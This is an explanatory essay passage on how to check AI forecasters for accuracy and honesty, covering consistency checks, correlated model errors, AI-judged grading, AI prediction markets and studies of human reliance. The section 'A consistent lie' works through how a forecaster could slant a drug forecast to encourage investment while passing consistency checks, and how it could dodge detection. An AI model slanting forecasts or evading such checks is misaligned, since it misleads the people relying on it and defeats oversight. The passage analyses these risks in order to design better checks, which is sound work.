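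Their solution uses the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, they generate related ones, such as its opposite or the same question with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 researches and forecasts each separately. A smaller model, which they trained for accuracy and consistency, then reads all the forecasts and the reasons for them and revises each one. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. GPT-5.1's original probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, and the revisions reduced that gap to about 7 points.

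Making the forecasts consistent without reading the reasons improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, while averaging ten forecasts for the same question improved it by 6.6%. The full method did better than either, but much of its benefit may come from making more forecasts per question.

Training a model to be consistent makes its consistency less useful as evidence of other qualities, such as accuracy, because the model may learn to pass the consistency checks without improving in other ways. Checkers would need to keep some rules and questions out of training.

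### A consistent lie

A forecaster can also lie without breaking any consistency rule. Suppose it believes a new drug has a 30% chance of working, and that a drug that works has an 80% chance of approval by 2035. Its honest forecast that the drug will work and be approved by then is 24%. To encourage investment, it could instead report a 60% chance that the drug works, a 40% chance that it fails, and a 48% chance that it works and is approved. These false forecasts are also consistent, since 60% and 40% add up to 100%, and 48% is 80% of 60%.

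But lying becomes harder when the checker also asks about something that will resolve soon. Suppose early results will look good 90% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The honest chance of good early results is 41%, while the false forecast implies 62%. The forecaster can say 62% and risk a bad score, or say 41% and contradict itself. Over about 22 similar drugs, a bias of this size would reach two standard errors. The forecaster could avoid this by also lying about how informative early results are, so the checker would need separate evidence on that.

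Consistency checks also need care when publishing a forecast affects the event. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be correct once published, so two copies of an honest forecaster could give different answers without either being wrong. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet allow for this effect of publication.

### Asking other models

If one company's model gives an event a 20% chance and four others give it about 40%, the first deserves a closer look. How much the comparison reveals depends on whether the models make independent mistakes. For n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of c with one another:

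typical error of the average = typical error of one × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

Suppose ten forecasters are each typically 10 points off. If their errors are independent, their average is about 3 points off. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is 8 points off, and using a thousand such forecasters would only reduce that to 7.7.

AI models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking the best forecaster against the second best may therefore fail to reveal errors that both make.

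The evidence from forecasting itself is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. However, Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who gave heads a 50% chance on every coin toss would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, though neither had made a mistake. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that all three models gave "yes" too much probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a bias that averaging their forecasts would not have removed.

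Estimates of fixed quantities avoid the problem of shared luck. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their errors had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 even after allowing for the size of the numbers. A team of 30 agents typically had only 1% to 2% less error than a single agent. Larger models that do their own research might differ more, especially if they find different evidence.

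Using one AI to grade another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake.

People could provide a more independent check, but only if they don't get their opinions from the same models. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus users' forecasts had moved toward the models' after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and found no clear effect beyond what would be expected from both moving toward the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only the first months after the launch, when far fewer people used AI to forecast.

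### Markets in which AIs bet against one another

Alexander proposes letting AI forecasters compete in prediction markets. If two of them give different forecasts of how a presidency will turn out, people could trust the one that wins money from the others, or use the market price to avoid relying on any single AI. Because AI forecasts are cheap, hundreds of agents could bet on each question, and the public could submit questions.

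An AI that slanted its forecasts would tend to lose money in such a market if other traders had better information. Suppose it pushes the price of a $1 contract down to 20 cents when the event has a 40% chance of happening. Other AIs can buy at 20 cents and expect to double their money, and their purchases push the price back up. Forecasters that have won money on earlier questions also gain more influence over the price, which doesn't happen when forecasts are simply averaged.

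This correction is much weaker for distant events. If the contract pays out in 14 years, 20 cents invested elsewhere at 5% a year would grow to almost 40 cents by then. A trader would gain practically nothing by correcting the price, unless the market paid interest on the money staked. Markets also can't settle bets on what would have happened under a policy that nobody chose. And if all the AIs share a mistake, none of them will bet against it.

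Some AIs copy market prices, so their agreement with a market doesn't confirm that its price is right. An independent check would require some of the AIs to forecast without seeing the price.

### Do explanations help?

A forecaster can also give its reasons, which a person may be able to judge without being a better forecaster. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyzed more than 55,000 forecasts that people had explained in writing during IARPA's tournament. Explanation quality had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy and was more useful for identifying poor forecasters than the best ones. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the link could be weaker for them.

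Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

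On logic questions from a law school entrance test, explanations did help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The two experiments may differ because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, while an explanation of a forecast usually depends on facts outside the text and on how much weight each deserves.

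Checking those facts may therefore be more useful than reading the argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. Checking sources also can't reveal what the forecaster left out. A slanted forecast could cite ten true facts that favor an event and omit one that makes it unlikely.

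### How people use AI forecasts

People already give AI forecasts a lot of weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They moved about 65% of the way toward one AI adviser's forecast and 55% toward another's, though both estimates are quite uncertain. If an AI is twice as accurate as a person and its errors are independent of the person's, the person should move 80% of the way, so these participants might have forecast better by trusting the AI more. But if the AI had slanted its forecast by 20 points, their revised forecasts would have shifted by 11 to 13 points as a result.

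Even flawed advice can improve forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One group's assistant had instructions to follow superforecasters' methods, a second group's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and a third group's was a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The first two groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than the third. Without one unusual question, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one. The experiment used much older models, and its flawed assistant wasn't designed to push people toward a particular answer.

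A more recent pilot suggests that results depend on how people work with the AI. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some worked without AI and others with one of four language models. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had used the model.

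| Way of working | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The models alone averaged 0.055 and the market price scored 0.035. People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The most accurate group left the data to the model and looked for events that might change the outcome or facts not yet reflected in the market price.

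These differences may not come from the way people worked. Two of the groups had only nine people each, Ming formed the groups after the fact, and each team answered a different random set of ten questions. People in the most accurate group also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning.

None of these experiments tested whether people can catch a forecaster that is usually better than they are but occasionally misleads them. Researchers could test this by secretly shifting one forecast in ten by 20 points and having the AI write an equally fluent explanation for it. If people moved as far toward the shifted forecasts as toward the unaltered ones, reading the explanations would not have protected them.
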